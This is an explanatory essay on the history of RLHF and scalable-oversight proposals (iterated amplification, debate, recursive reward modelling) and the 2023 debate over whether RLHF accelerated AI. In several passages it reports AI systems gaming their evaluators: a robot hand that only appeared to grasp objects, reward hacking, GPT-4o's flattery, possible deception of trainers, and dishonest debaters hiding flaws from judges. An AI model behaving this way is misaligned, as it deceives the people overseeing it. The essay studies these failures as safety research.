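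Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they said, people from the affected groups should help to define good behaviour and work as labelers. OpenAI wrote in its post that the technique is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be".

Hiring a wider range of labelers wouldn't be enough, because the method fits a single reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in reward of 0.41. If the starting model writes both answers equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 writes A about 58 times as often as B, a 98–2 split. The comparisons can't settle whether a modest majority should get its way nearly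 every time, so somebody still has to decide that.

The question was still open when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that one default can't capture every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It planned to let users choose among several personalities, and said it was exploring ways to use broader, democratic feedback to shape the defaults. The second idea is close to what Stiennon and colleagues had recommended five years earlier.

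### "Misalignment" in 2017 and 2020

The 2020 paper also gives a long-term motive. A summariser that makes up a fact does little harm, and anyone can catch the mistake by reading the source. Stiennon and colleagues expected more powerful systems with more important jobs to make subtler, more safety-critical mistakes. In their impact statement, they connect this to the complaint about imitation, arguing that a car that imitates human drivers may be much less safe than one that optimises for what people prefer. The paper presents this motive after its list of results, whereas the OpenAI post brings up safety near the start and treats the test on useful tasks as the short-term part of the plan.

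In 2017 Christiano and colleagues were concerned about misalignment with "our values", while in 2020 the concern was misalignment with "what humans want them to do". The later target is more modest, since people can want a machine to do something that goes against their own values or someone else's. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can ask labelers whether a summary is what they wanted, but it's not obvious what to ask them about their values.

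Stiennon and colleagues also used the word "misalignment" for an everyday fault, the gap between predicting human text and writing good text. By their account, a summariser that invents a fact is already misaligned, so work on summaries counts as work on the larger problem. Their over-optimisation result bears most directly on that problem. People could read a post and see that its summary was bad, which is how the researchers discovered that the reward model's scores had gone wrong. If the mistakes had been as hard to spot as the researchers expected those of future systems to be, the labelers might have approved the bad summaries, and the scores would have kept rising with no evidence that they were wrong.

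## Preparing to supervise work that people cannot judge unaided

In 2017 OpenAI had already encountered a mistake that its evaluators could not see. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI gave this example in the post where it admitted that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition.

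The robot could fool the evaluators without intending to, because in a flat picture a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Both therefore earn the same votes, and hovering in front is presumably easier to learn. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the reward model's error. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which gave the evaluators better information about depth.

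They could do this because they knew the robot wasn't holding anything and knew which fact the evaluators were missing. Christiano has described a harder case, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it. But if they always refuse what they don't understand, they permanently give up much of what AI could do for them.

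Researchers call methods for supervising such work scalable oversight. In 2018, people who had worked on the 2017 paper published three proposals in which AI systems help a person judge other AI systems.

### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) addressed tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't do these tasks alone, and can't take in enough information to judge an agent that does them. The agent could be judged by its results, but it would learn very slowly if it had to wait several years for figures on economic growth. They warned that an agent trained instead to maximise a quick proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, might manipulate users into giving high ratings. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of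 2025 was a mild form of such manipulation.

Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert, H, and an agent, X, that answers questions. H can put smaller questions to copies of X before answering a hard one. The authors used the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying out the design. Training would go roughly like this:

1. H thinks of a smaller question that would help, perhaps which parts of the design nobody has built before. H can do this without reading the whole document.
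2. A copy of X answers the smaller question from the document. H asks a few more in the same way.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that final answer directly, and the improved X helps H with the next questions.

At first the model X answers at random and can't help the human H, so it can learn only the simple answers that H gives alone. Once X has learned those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. If every question splits into five parts, four rounds of splitting produce 625 small questions, but H never has to combine more than five answers at once. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses questions and combines answers.

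This process uses no written reward function and no outside measure of a good answer. H's idea of a good answer shapes the process only through the questions H asks and how H uses the replies.

The experiments used five small puzzles. In one, X received a fixed way of shuffling 64 numbers and had to work out where a number would end up after up to 64 shuffles. One way to split this question is to ask where the number is after half the shuffles, and then where the other half would take it. X learned to solve the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

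The experiments showed that training stays stable when the agent learns from a team that includes copies of itself. A hand-written program, rather than a human expert, split up the tasks, and the paper acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The method depends on people being able to break a hard judgement into easy ones, which remained an assumption.

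### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks than the backflip, which people can judge but can't demonstrate. In these harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that objection.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed training AI agents to debate each other as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing many games.

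In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure at any of these stages and been wrong, so the debate continues until one agent believes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

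The judge hears very little of what could be said about holidays. If every statement had ten possible replies, a debate of six statements could take a million different courses, and the judge follows only one. "AI safety via debate" argued that one is enough if both agents play as well as possible, since each will choose its strongest available reply. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate two Go professionals' moves can still learn something about which player is stronger by seeing who wins.

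They made the argument precise by replacing the person with a fast algorithm, H. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice after hearing question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

When a person judges a finished answer, as in the 2017 method, there only has to be some answer x that the judge accepts. Bob's part adds the condition "for every y", so Alice's statement has to survive the best objection anyone could make. Each further turn adds another such condition. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

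One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She then has to say how many are below 500,000. If she truthfully says 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many, so Bob points to that half. They keep halving the disputed range until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

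Whether debate works with human judges depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. The paper's proof can't settle it, because the proof assumes perfect players and a judge who never errs on the small question left at the end of the debate.

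In the only experiment in "AI safety via debate", two agents competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four, removing more than 70 percent of the errors in both cases. But the agents could reveal only real pixels, and according to the paper, debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge cannot be a lie. A debater who writes in English can misquote, exaggerate or appeal to a prejudice. Debates in natural language were left to later work because the dialogue models of 2018 were still far from human performance.

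### Recursive reward modeling

The third proposal came from DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, in which Leike and colleagues wrote that people cannot use reward modelling unaided for outcomes they struggle to evaluate, such as machine code, a folded protein or a new gene in an ecosystem. They suggested training a series of agents. The first, A₁, learns a task that people can judge, from ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps people judge a second agent, A₂, as it learns a harder task, and A₂ helps them judge A₃.

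One of the originators' examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to compare two 100,000-word novels. Making 5,500 such comparisons, the number used to teach an agent one Atari game in 2017, would take about 73,000 hours, or more than 36 years of full-time work.

Leike and his co-authors proposed giving the reader assistants. One agent might summarise the plot while others trace how the characters develop, check the grammar or assess the flow of the prose. If the agents' reports came to 2,500 words per novel, a person could compare two novels in 20 minutes, and 5,500 comparisons would take about 1,800 hours. That is still a lot, but OpenAI paid for thousands of hours of labelling in 2020.

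The assistants also need training. An unaided person would have to read a whole novel to tell whether a plot summary is accurate, but a 4,000-word chapter takes only 16 minutes to read. People can therefore judge summaries of single chapters and train a model to write them. They can then judge a summary of the whole novel by comparing it with the model's summaries of its 25 chapters.

The arrangement can fail if the person leaves something out when dividing up the evaluation. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, the writing agent could learn to copy other books without losing reward. Leike and colleagues hoped that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could point out what the list had missed.

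Errors may also build up. If a chapter summary leaves out a murderer's motive, someone who reads only the summaries will think the ending makes no sense and mark down a good novel. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" called it an important open question whether such mistakes grow from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them. If the errors stay small, the paper suggested, one could argue by induction, as in a mathematical proof, that all the agents are aligned, because people judged the first agent directly and each agent was good enough to help judge the next.

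These proposals overlap. Leike and colleagues described theirs as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano's group had used supervised learning. But the proposals did not depend equally on the 2017 method:

| Proposal | What the person does | What helps the person | Role of a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Splits a question and combines the answers | Copies of the agent in training | None in the 2018 experiments, though the authors expected one in many important applications |
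| Debate | Picks the winner | The opposing debater's objections | A reward model can judge most debates, to save people's time |
| Recursive reward modeling | Gives feedback on outcomes | Agents trained earlier | Needed at every step |

Recursive reward modeling could not work without the 2017 method of learning from human preferences. Debate would probably take too much human labor without it, since people would have to judge every game. Amplification was less closely connected to the method, at least in the form tested.

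### The plan before and after the 2017 paper

The main text of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling. The last two omissions mean little, because nobody had published those methods yet. But Christiano had been writing about amplification and the cost of human feedback for some time.

Christiano later dated his first post on the subject to 2015. *Efficient feedback*, an undated post from his AI control blog that is available on Arbital, contains most of the 2017 design. It describes a question-answering system that learns from people's ratings. Because the answers change as the system improves, people have to keep rating new ones, which is expensive. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning at the same time. He also preferred comparisons to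 scores in one respect, because people would have to keep adjusting scores as the answers got better.

Christiano made this proposal because he thought that more human involvement in training tends to make AI easier to control, and that several promising approaches would need a lot of it. He wrote in the post that the cost of feedback already seemed to be an obstacle to experimenting with them. Another early post, Arbital's *Reward engineering*, repeats the proposal in one sentence.

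Christiano set out a broader goal in his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*. For any AI system that works, he wanted an aligned version that is nearly as efficient and stays aligned as the underlying techniques improve. Otherwise, he warned, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

By March 2017, three months before the paper appeared, he had a specific plan that included reward learning. A person trains an agent through a learned reward, then gets, say, an hour to think and may consult that agent thousands of times. Together they are slow but more capable than either alone, and they supply the reward for training a better agent. He thought there was perhaps as high as a 50 percent chance that this basic strategy could eventually train well-behaved, state-of-the-art agents of the kind that learn by RL without planning ahead.

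He also worked out what the plan might cost. Suppose that reward learning and precautions against unexpected behaviour slow training by 10 percent. Suppose also that the assisted person costs 1,000 times as much to consult as the agent costs to run, and that training consults the person once for every 10,000 times it runs the agent. The extra cost is then

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

which he said he would be happy with. In the Atari experiments published that June, people made one comparison for about every 9,000 steps, a rate of 0.011 percent. The near match may be a coincidence, but it shows why the paper's requirement of economy with feedback mattered to the plan. If each agent in the series had needed a hundred times as many judgements, the extra cost would have been over 1,000 percent.

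Christiano also wrote in March that he had recently put building a practical implementation ahead of solving the remaining conceptual problems. The June paper seems to be part of that implementation, though it doesn't say so. OpenAI's post described such techniques as a step towards safe AI systems that can learn "human-centric goals", and the two laboratories planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. The post didn't mention that people might need AI to help them judge.

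The later documents stated this aim more openly. In 2018 the debate and amplification papers both cited the 2017 method as suitable for tasks that a person can judge, then addressed tasks that a person can't. In a 2019 post, OpenAI wrote that reward learning for language "is a step towards scalable safety methods" and named debate and amplification. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues said they were "particularly interested" in extending human feedback to tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's outputs.

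Christiano's posts show that he had this more ambitious purpose in mind before the method succeeded, which these published documents alone would leave in doubt. The posts don't settle the question for his five co-authors on the 2017 paper, although Amodei co-wrote the papers on amplification and debate, and Leike led the work on recursive reward modeling. Christiano remembered that Irving, who did not co-write the 2017 paper, also had debate in mind from the beginning.

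### Christiano's account in 2023

In January 2023, Christiano recalled that since 2015 he had expected simple versions of the approach to run into difficulties and thought they might prove totally unworkable. People might be unable to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, or an AI might behave well during training and then turn on people too fast for them to correct it. He was interested in amplification and other ways to overcome these difficulties, but he remembered that most machine-learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Nobody would work on the deeper flaws of a method they didn't expect to run at all, so he worked on RLHF, he wrote, to "facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

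The earlier documents support the first half of that phrase well. *Efficient feedback* treats the amount of human judgement required as an obstacle to research on more ambitious methods, and the plan of March 2017 depends on learning from an overseer who is consulted sparingly. The part about motivating other researchers is harder to confirm. A paper meant to draw attention to the method's deeper flaws might have discussed them, but the 2017 paper dealt mainly with how much human feedback the method needed and how well it performed, and the robot hand appeared only in the blog post. Perhaps Christiano thought that a working system would be more persuasive than a warning. He argued roughly this in 2023, when he said it was unconvincing to tell people that RLHF would fail in some way if nobody had built it or seen the failure.

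Christiano remembered seeing the basic method as something to build so that people could find out what was wrong with it, but not everyone saw it that way. In 2018 Leike and colleagues wrote that reward modelling was meant to be a "one-stop solution" for a whole class of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off and agents that cheat when unsupervised. They argued that a correct learned reward would not encourage such behaviour. They did not promise success, and thought reward hacking was possibly the approach's greatest weakness, but they hoped that better reward models would solve most of these problems.

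### Does the method hide problems?

Critics in the AI safety community have objected that RLHF can hide the problems it was supposed to help solve. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, so bad behaviour that looks fine remains. A developer who sees only behaviour that looks good may feel safe and have less reason to look for a deeper solution. The robot hand illustrates the objection, because the task looked finished on video when it was not.

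Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study them. They could also have a weak overseer train a model and a stronger overseer check the results, which would show how a model comes to mislead the people judging it. He thought RLHF made realistic examples of such failures much easier to produce. He doubted that holding back RLHF would force anyone into a deeper solution, because he thought developers who met a problem it could fix would use it later or cover the problem up in some cruder way.

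The record from 2017 to 2020 supports his point about producing examples. Researchers learned something specific about how learned rewards fail from the robot hand, the summaries that copied and the over-optimised summaries. But in each case somebody could judge the result better than the evaluators or the reward model could. The researchers knew that the hand was empty, and they could read the articles behind the copied summaries. Experiments with a weak and a strong overseer also depend on someone knowing the answer. They can show whether a form of assistance helps in such cases, but people then have to hope that it also helps where nobody knows. His reply is therefore a better answer to the complaint that RLHF prevents research on hidden failures than to the worry that a developer may deploy a system with such a failure.

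A broader objection is that people may never be able to supervise very capable AI by evaluating what it does, even with help. RLHF would then be a dead end, and it may have drawn researchers away from better ideas. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful argument if it were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would not be real, but he disputed the premise. He wrote that most of the expected difficulties arise once AI is beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He considered it a completely open empirical question how likely a model is to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but couldn't establish that its probability was 90 percent rather than 50.

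The criticism he found most convincing concerned timing. In a discussion below his post, he wrote that most of the work meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked very well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suit smaller models. He had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. (He also answered the charge that RLHF had sped up the commercial development of AI.)

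### What became of the three proposals

Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to the introduction to his interview with Filan (2021). He left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the team. That year OpenAI's researchers published a system that summarises whole novels in much the way described above. A model summarises short sections, then summarises those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the book. Labelers could judge the later stages quickly without having read the book. The summaries made sense, but only a few matched the quality of human-written ones.

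This was the first time the team had combined learning from human feedback with splitting up a task too long for people to judge directly. The method suited a novel because the main difficulty was length, and a person who can read a chapter can judge a summary of it. Splitting up the argument for a particle accelerator wouldn't be enough for a person who knows no physics, because they couldn't judge even one page of it.

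The proof in the 2018 debate paper assumes that both sides can work out the consequences of every argument. In a December 2020 update, researchers working on debate described a theoretical difficulty that they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that is too hard for an honest opponent to find. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong. In the example with the primes, Bob wins only because he can count the primes in each half.

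Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme might require the honest side to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 50, 2⁵⁰ steps is more than a thousand trillion. They designed new rules under which an honest debater can always succeed with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. If the number grows with the cube of the size, for instance, the same problem takes 125,000 steps. The new rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the earlier scheme for simulations did not. Irving and his co-authors have continued this theoretical work, including in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

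These results are about ideal debaters and can't establish that people make good judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) supports the view that they do, but the question was still open in autumn 2026. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, disputes the hope that an honest debater will win simply by being honest. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debate statements written from a fixed set of facts and a separate style plan, so that the wording can change while the evidence stays the same. If judges' decisions depend on the wording, a debater can win without the better case, and the central claim of 2018 fails for those judges.

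Some researchers have nevertheless begun to work out how a developer could rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Such an argument needs evidence that the oversight works on that system. In an undated talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said of the methods proposed over the years for scalable oversight, "We don't really know how well they work".

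## Practical and commercial uses the authors expected

The researchers who built the method wrote much more about its possible uses than about what anyone might sell. Two other OpenAI documents from 2020 supply some of the commercial side. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper on human preferences also worked on it. *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, June 2020) announced a service that let customers' software use GPT-3 and related models.

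| Date | Source | Usefulness in general | Products and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | A wider reach for deep RL and a step towards practical applications | None named |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Ordering food, answering emails, software engineering, running a business | No product, but aligned training should carry no penalty in cost or performance |
| September 2019 | OpenAI, post on GPT-2 | Correcting mistakes that supervised learning misses | None named |
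| May 2020 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | Virtual assistants, as an example of a useful language system | The running cost of large models, as an obstacle to practical use |
| June 2020 | OpenAI, API announcement | Almost any task in English | A commercial service, with tuning by human feedback as an option |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Dialogue, translation, question answering, speech, music, recommendations, driving | No product, but a warning about user-facing deployment |

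### From games to office work

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues claimed the first evidence that learning from preferences can scale up economically to the strongest RL systems, meaning that the labels for an agent cost about as much as its computing. They called this a step towards practical applications of deep RL to "complex real-world tasks", and thought that removing the need for a written reward could make machine learning more broadly useful. They named no industry, customer or product. They mentioned cleaning a table and scrambling an egg only to illustrate a difficulty, and did not predict that a robot would do either.

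A year later, Leike and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal of machine-learning research was to go beyond games and improve people's lives, and they gave more specific examples, from ordering food to running a business. They argued that nearly every economically valuable task people do on a computer could become an RL problem in which the agent uses a mouse and keyboard. These tasks lack a reward function, and a reward model would supply one.

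They also saw that practical uses, unlike games, involve mistakes that are unacceptable even once. An Atari agent can crash a thousand times and start again, but there are emails that a personal assistant should never write, and a cooking robot might use a poisonous ingredient. Feedback on past behaviour comes too late to prevent such mistakes. Their proposal also covered only one agent serving one user. They set aside how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, a problem that any product with many customers would face from the start.

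### No penalty for alignment

Leike and colleagues wanted their solution to be economical, meaning that training aligned agents "should not face drawbacks in cost and performance" compared with other ways of training agents. They reasoned that such drawbacks would give developers a reason to build unaligned agents. For example, if aligning an office assistant added 20 percent to the training bill, a company that skipped this step could charge less and take customers from a competitor that didn't.

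They gave several reasons to think that reward modelling could meet this standard. People don't have to judge everything the agent does, or know how to do the task themselves. Developers can check separately whether the reward model captures the goal and whether the policy pursues it. When someone invents a better RL agent, developers can use it in the same setup, so progress in RL also improves the aligned agent. But Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents exploited frozen reward models in three games, so a stronger agent may need new labels.

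Some of the alternatives looked expensive. Leike and colleagues estimated that it would cost $50 million to annotate every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, as a source of information about what people want. They based this on 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work. They thought imitation learning was unlikely to compete in the longer term, because it needs expert demonstrations and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it copies. But they considered it a strong alternative as a stepping stone, for training AI research assistants.

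A method that meets the requirement gives companies a commercial reason to use it, which is what Leike and his co-authors wanted. But it may also make AI systems easier to sell, which some people concerned about AI safety later counted as a harm.

### Language, before there was a product

In its 2019 post, OpenAI called language a key ingredient in making RL "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The argument for practicality was mainly that RL can correct a model's mistakes where imitation can't. Ziegler and colleagues did not propose a use for cheerful stories. They published their code, some of the labels and a small tuned model with 124 million parameters. This doesn't look like preparation for a product, although AI laboratories often published such things at the time.

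Other researchers were closer to everyday applications. Ziegler and colleagues cited two groups that had trained dialogue systems on people's preferences, a third that had asked people what a dialogue system should have said, and a fourth that had used human evaluations to improve translation. Conversation was already an established use for human feedback when OpenAI's researchers listed it the following year.

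### The list of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method could apply to any task where people can compare samples, "including dialogue, machine translation, question answering, speech synthesis, and music generation". In most of these tasks it is hard to write a formula for quality, but people can tell which of two results they prefer, such as which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural. Question answering is harder because, as OpenAI acknowledged in its companion post, some answers would take a person a lot of research to verify.

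Part of the method already had a commercial history. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to research on ranking, which others had applied to search results, using either people's ratings or records of what users clicked.

They also suggested that learning from preferences might improve YouTube's recommendations, which they wrote can promote click-bait when optimised for a simple proxy. Optimising directly for people's preferences might bring such systems closer to human well-being. How much closer would depend on what the company asked people. For example, viewers might be less likely to choose click-bait after watching both videos than after seeing only the thumbnails.

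Their other example was safer driving. They tested neither idea. Comparisons are harder to get for driving than for summaries, because the most important ones involve accidents and would have to come from a simulator or rare recordings.

Because small models trained with human feedback can beat much larger ones, OpenAI called the procedure more cost-effective than simply scaling up for "training high-quality models on specific tasks". The computing needed to write each word grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model should cost about a ninth as much to run as the 12-billion-parameter model it beat. Whether that saving covers the cost of labelling depends on how many summaries are produced. At the 2017 minimum wage, 2,000 hours of labelling cost $14,500. If the larger model cost one cent per summary and the smaller one a ninth of that, the labelling would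 pay for itself after about 1.6 million summaries. A popular website could produce that many quickly, but a law firm probably never would.

The claim also covers only specific tasks. If every new task needed thousands of hours of labelling, the method would suit a few large applications and little else. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training a model to predict feedback across many tasks, which might reduce the number of labels each task needs.

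### GPT-3 and the first product

GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict text, not to do any specific task, and users could get it to do many things by showing it a few examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* states that this training weights every token equally, whether or not it matters. The developers suggested that it might be better to think of a virtual assistant, for example, as acting towards a goal rather than just predicting text. They expected pure prediction to hit limits as it scaled up. The promising remedies they listed included learning the objective from humans (for which they cited the 2019 paper), fine-tuning with RL, and adding images to the training data.

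This is brief but good evidence that people at OpenAI connected the method with assistants before the summarisation paper appeared. A page later, the GPT-3 team listed code and writing completion, grammar help, stories for games, better search results and answering questions as beneficial applications, but did not include assistants.

OpenAI went further in its June 2020 API announcement, saying that customers could improve the model's performance on a task by supplying examples or by "learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". So OpenAI was offering some form of training on human feedback at about the time it finished its work on summaries, and possibly three months before it published the results, though it updated the page in September and some of the wording may date from then. It didn't describe the technique, which may not have been the full method with a reward model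 and RL, or report that any customer had used it.

*Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described the API as the laboratory's first step into the corporate world. OpenAI called the API a source of revenue, a subject the research papers leave out, and said that selling access would help cover the costs of its mission and pay for research, safety and policy work. It also expected to learn from its customers what goes wrong when people use AI in the real world. The first companies to try the service included Reddit, Quizlet and Algolia. OpenAI later reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI did not attribute any of this demand to human feedback.

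### The harms and costs they foresaw

Stiennon and colleagues warned that malicious people could also use the method to train language models to be more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, to make people dependent on the technology, or to write large amounts of toxic text aimed at particular individuals. They considered preventing such misuse a significant challenge with few obvious solutions. The method is both useful and open to misuse because a reward model learns whatever its labelers reward. If labelers were paid to pick the more convincing lie, a language model trained with that reward model would learn to lie more convincingly.

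A few months earlier the GPT-3 team had asked professional threat analysts whether highly skilled groups, such as those with state backing, were using language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, partly because methods for controlling what the models write were at a very early stage. The team added that a disinformation bot that wrote nonsense one time in a hundred would still need a person to filter its posts. Learning from human feedback is a method for controlling what a model writes, so progress on it could make such a bot more reliable and language models more useful to propagandists as well as to honest companies.

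The 2020 warning about manipulation and dependence concerned people who intend harm. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 suggests that a company can cause a mild form of the same problem by accident when it trains a model on ordinary users' approval.

Stiennon and colleagues also expected their research to make it more likely that many jobs would be automated. They warned that large-scale unemployment could do significant harm without policies to soften its effects, but didn't say which jobs would be automated or when. The Reddit posts they trained on often contained offensive or biased material, which their models could reproduce, so they recommended a thorough study of potential harms before anyone deployed the models in user-facing applications.

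Training was also expensive. RL on OpenAI's larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and OpenAI noted that not all researchers have access to that much computing. It presented this as a limitation of the work, though the expense would also have given a well-funded company an advantage over its competitors.

### The product that nobody described

The researchers had thought about machines that hold conversations. Dialogue comes first on the 2020 list, the GPT-3 team mentioned virtual assistants, and Leike and his co-authors mentioned a personal assistant in 2018. But in these documents they did not describe a single assistant that would answer almost any question from anyone, or guess how many people would want one.

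OpenAI's rules for the API suggest that in 2020 the company would have been wary of an unrestricted chatbot. It reviewed each application before it went live, and a key factor was how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts especially susceptible to misuse. It suggested safeguards such as limiting topics, the length of inputs and outputs, and who could have access.

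The papers' lack of a forecast is weak evidence about what people privately expected, since companies don't usually announce product plans in research papers. The API announcement is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was trying to attract customers and wrote about developers building their own applications.

### From summaries to production

Christiano recalled in 2023 that he took over the language team after Irving left for DeepMind, and that the team polished the result in a follow-up paper on summaries until it seemed "production-ready". Some of the team then began applying the results in production. Ryan Lowe, who had co-written the paper on summaries, eventually led this effort, which became a separate team.

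"Production-ready" may be consistent with the paper's recommendation to study harms before deployment, though the two seem to conflict. The training method could be reliable enough for OpenAI to use on its products even if these particular models, trained on Reddit posts, were not fit for the public.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers applied the method to a broad class of written instructions. People preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

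### The dispute of 2023

ChatGPT's success made an old objection to RLHF research more pressing. If RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, it may also speed up progress towards dangerous ones. Christiano answered in January 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He said RLHF would matter more over time, but it would also become more certain that someone else would have developed it anyway.

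He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He argued that if people underestimated AI for longer, progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so he saw less value in an early delay.

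In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to it. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

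Habryka did not think others would have done the work soon anyway. He wrote that ChatGPT came out a year and a half after GPT-3, and that the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, counting from the launch of the GPT-3 API, which strengthens his point.

Habryka also argued that the effect was foreseeable. Over the previous two years he had told people, including Christiano, that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial products. He recalled Christiano replying that if that were true, more researchers interested in capabilities would be working on RLHF, though he acknowledged that he might be misremembering the details.

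Christiano gave most of the credit for ChatGPT to causes other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the public instead of serving developers, and had made it easy to try. ChatGPT also surprised people because most hadn't appreciated how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model tuned by supervised learning and a later one tuned with RLHF, and the later one was modestly better. He believed a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the work of Christiano's group.

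Habryka thought the disagreement probably depended on the claim about imitation. He thought that good conversations would have been much harder to produce than comparisons, and that OpenAI would have had less control over details such as keeping the model from saying controversial things. He saw this as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, it could matter a great deal commercially, because fear of bad answers can keep a company from releasing a product.

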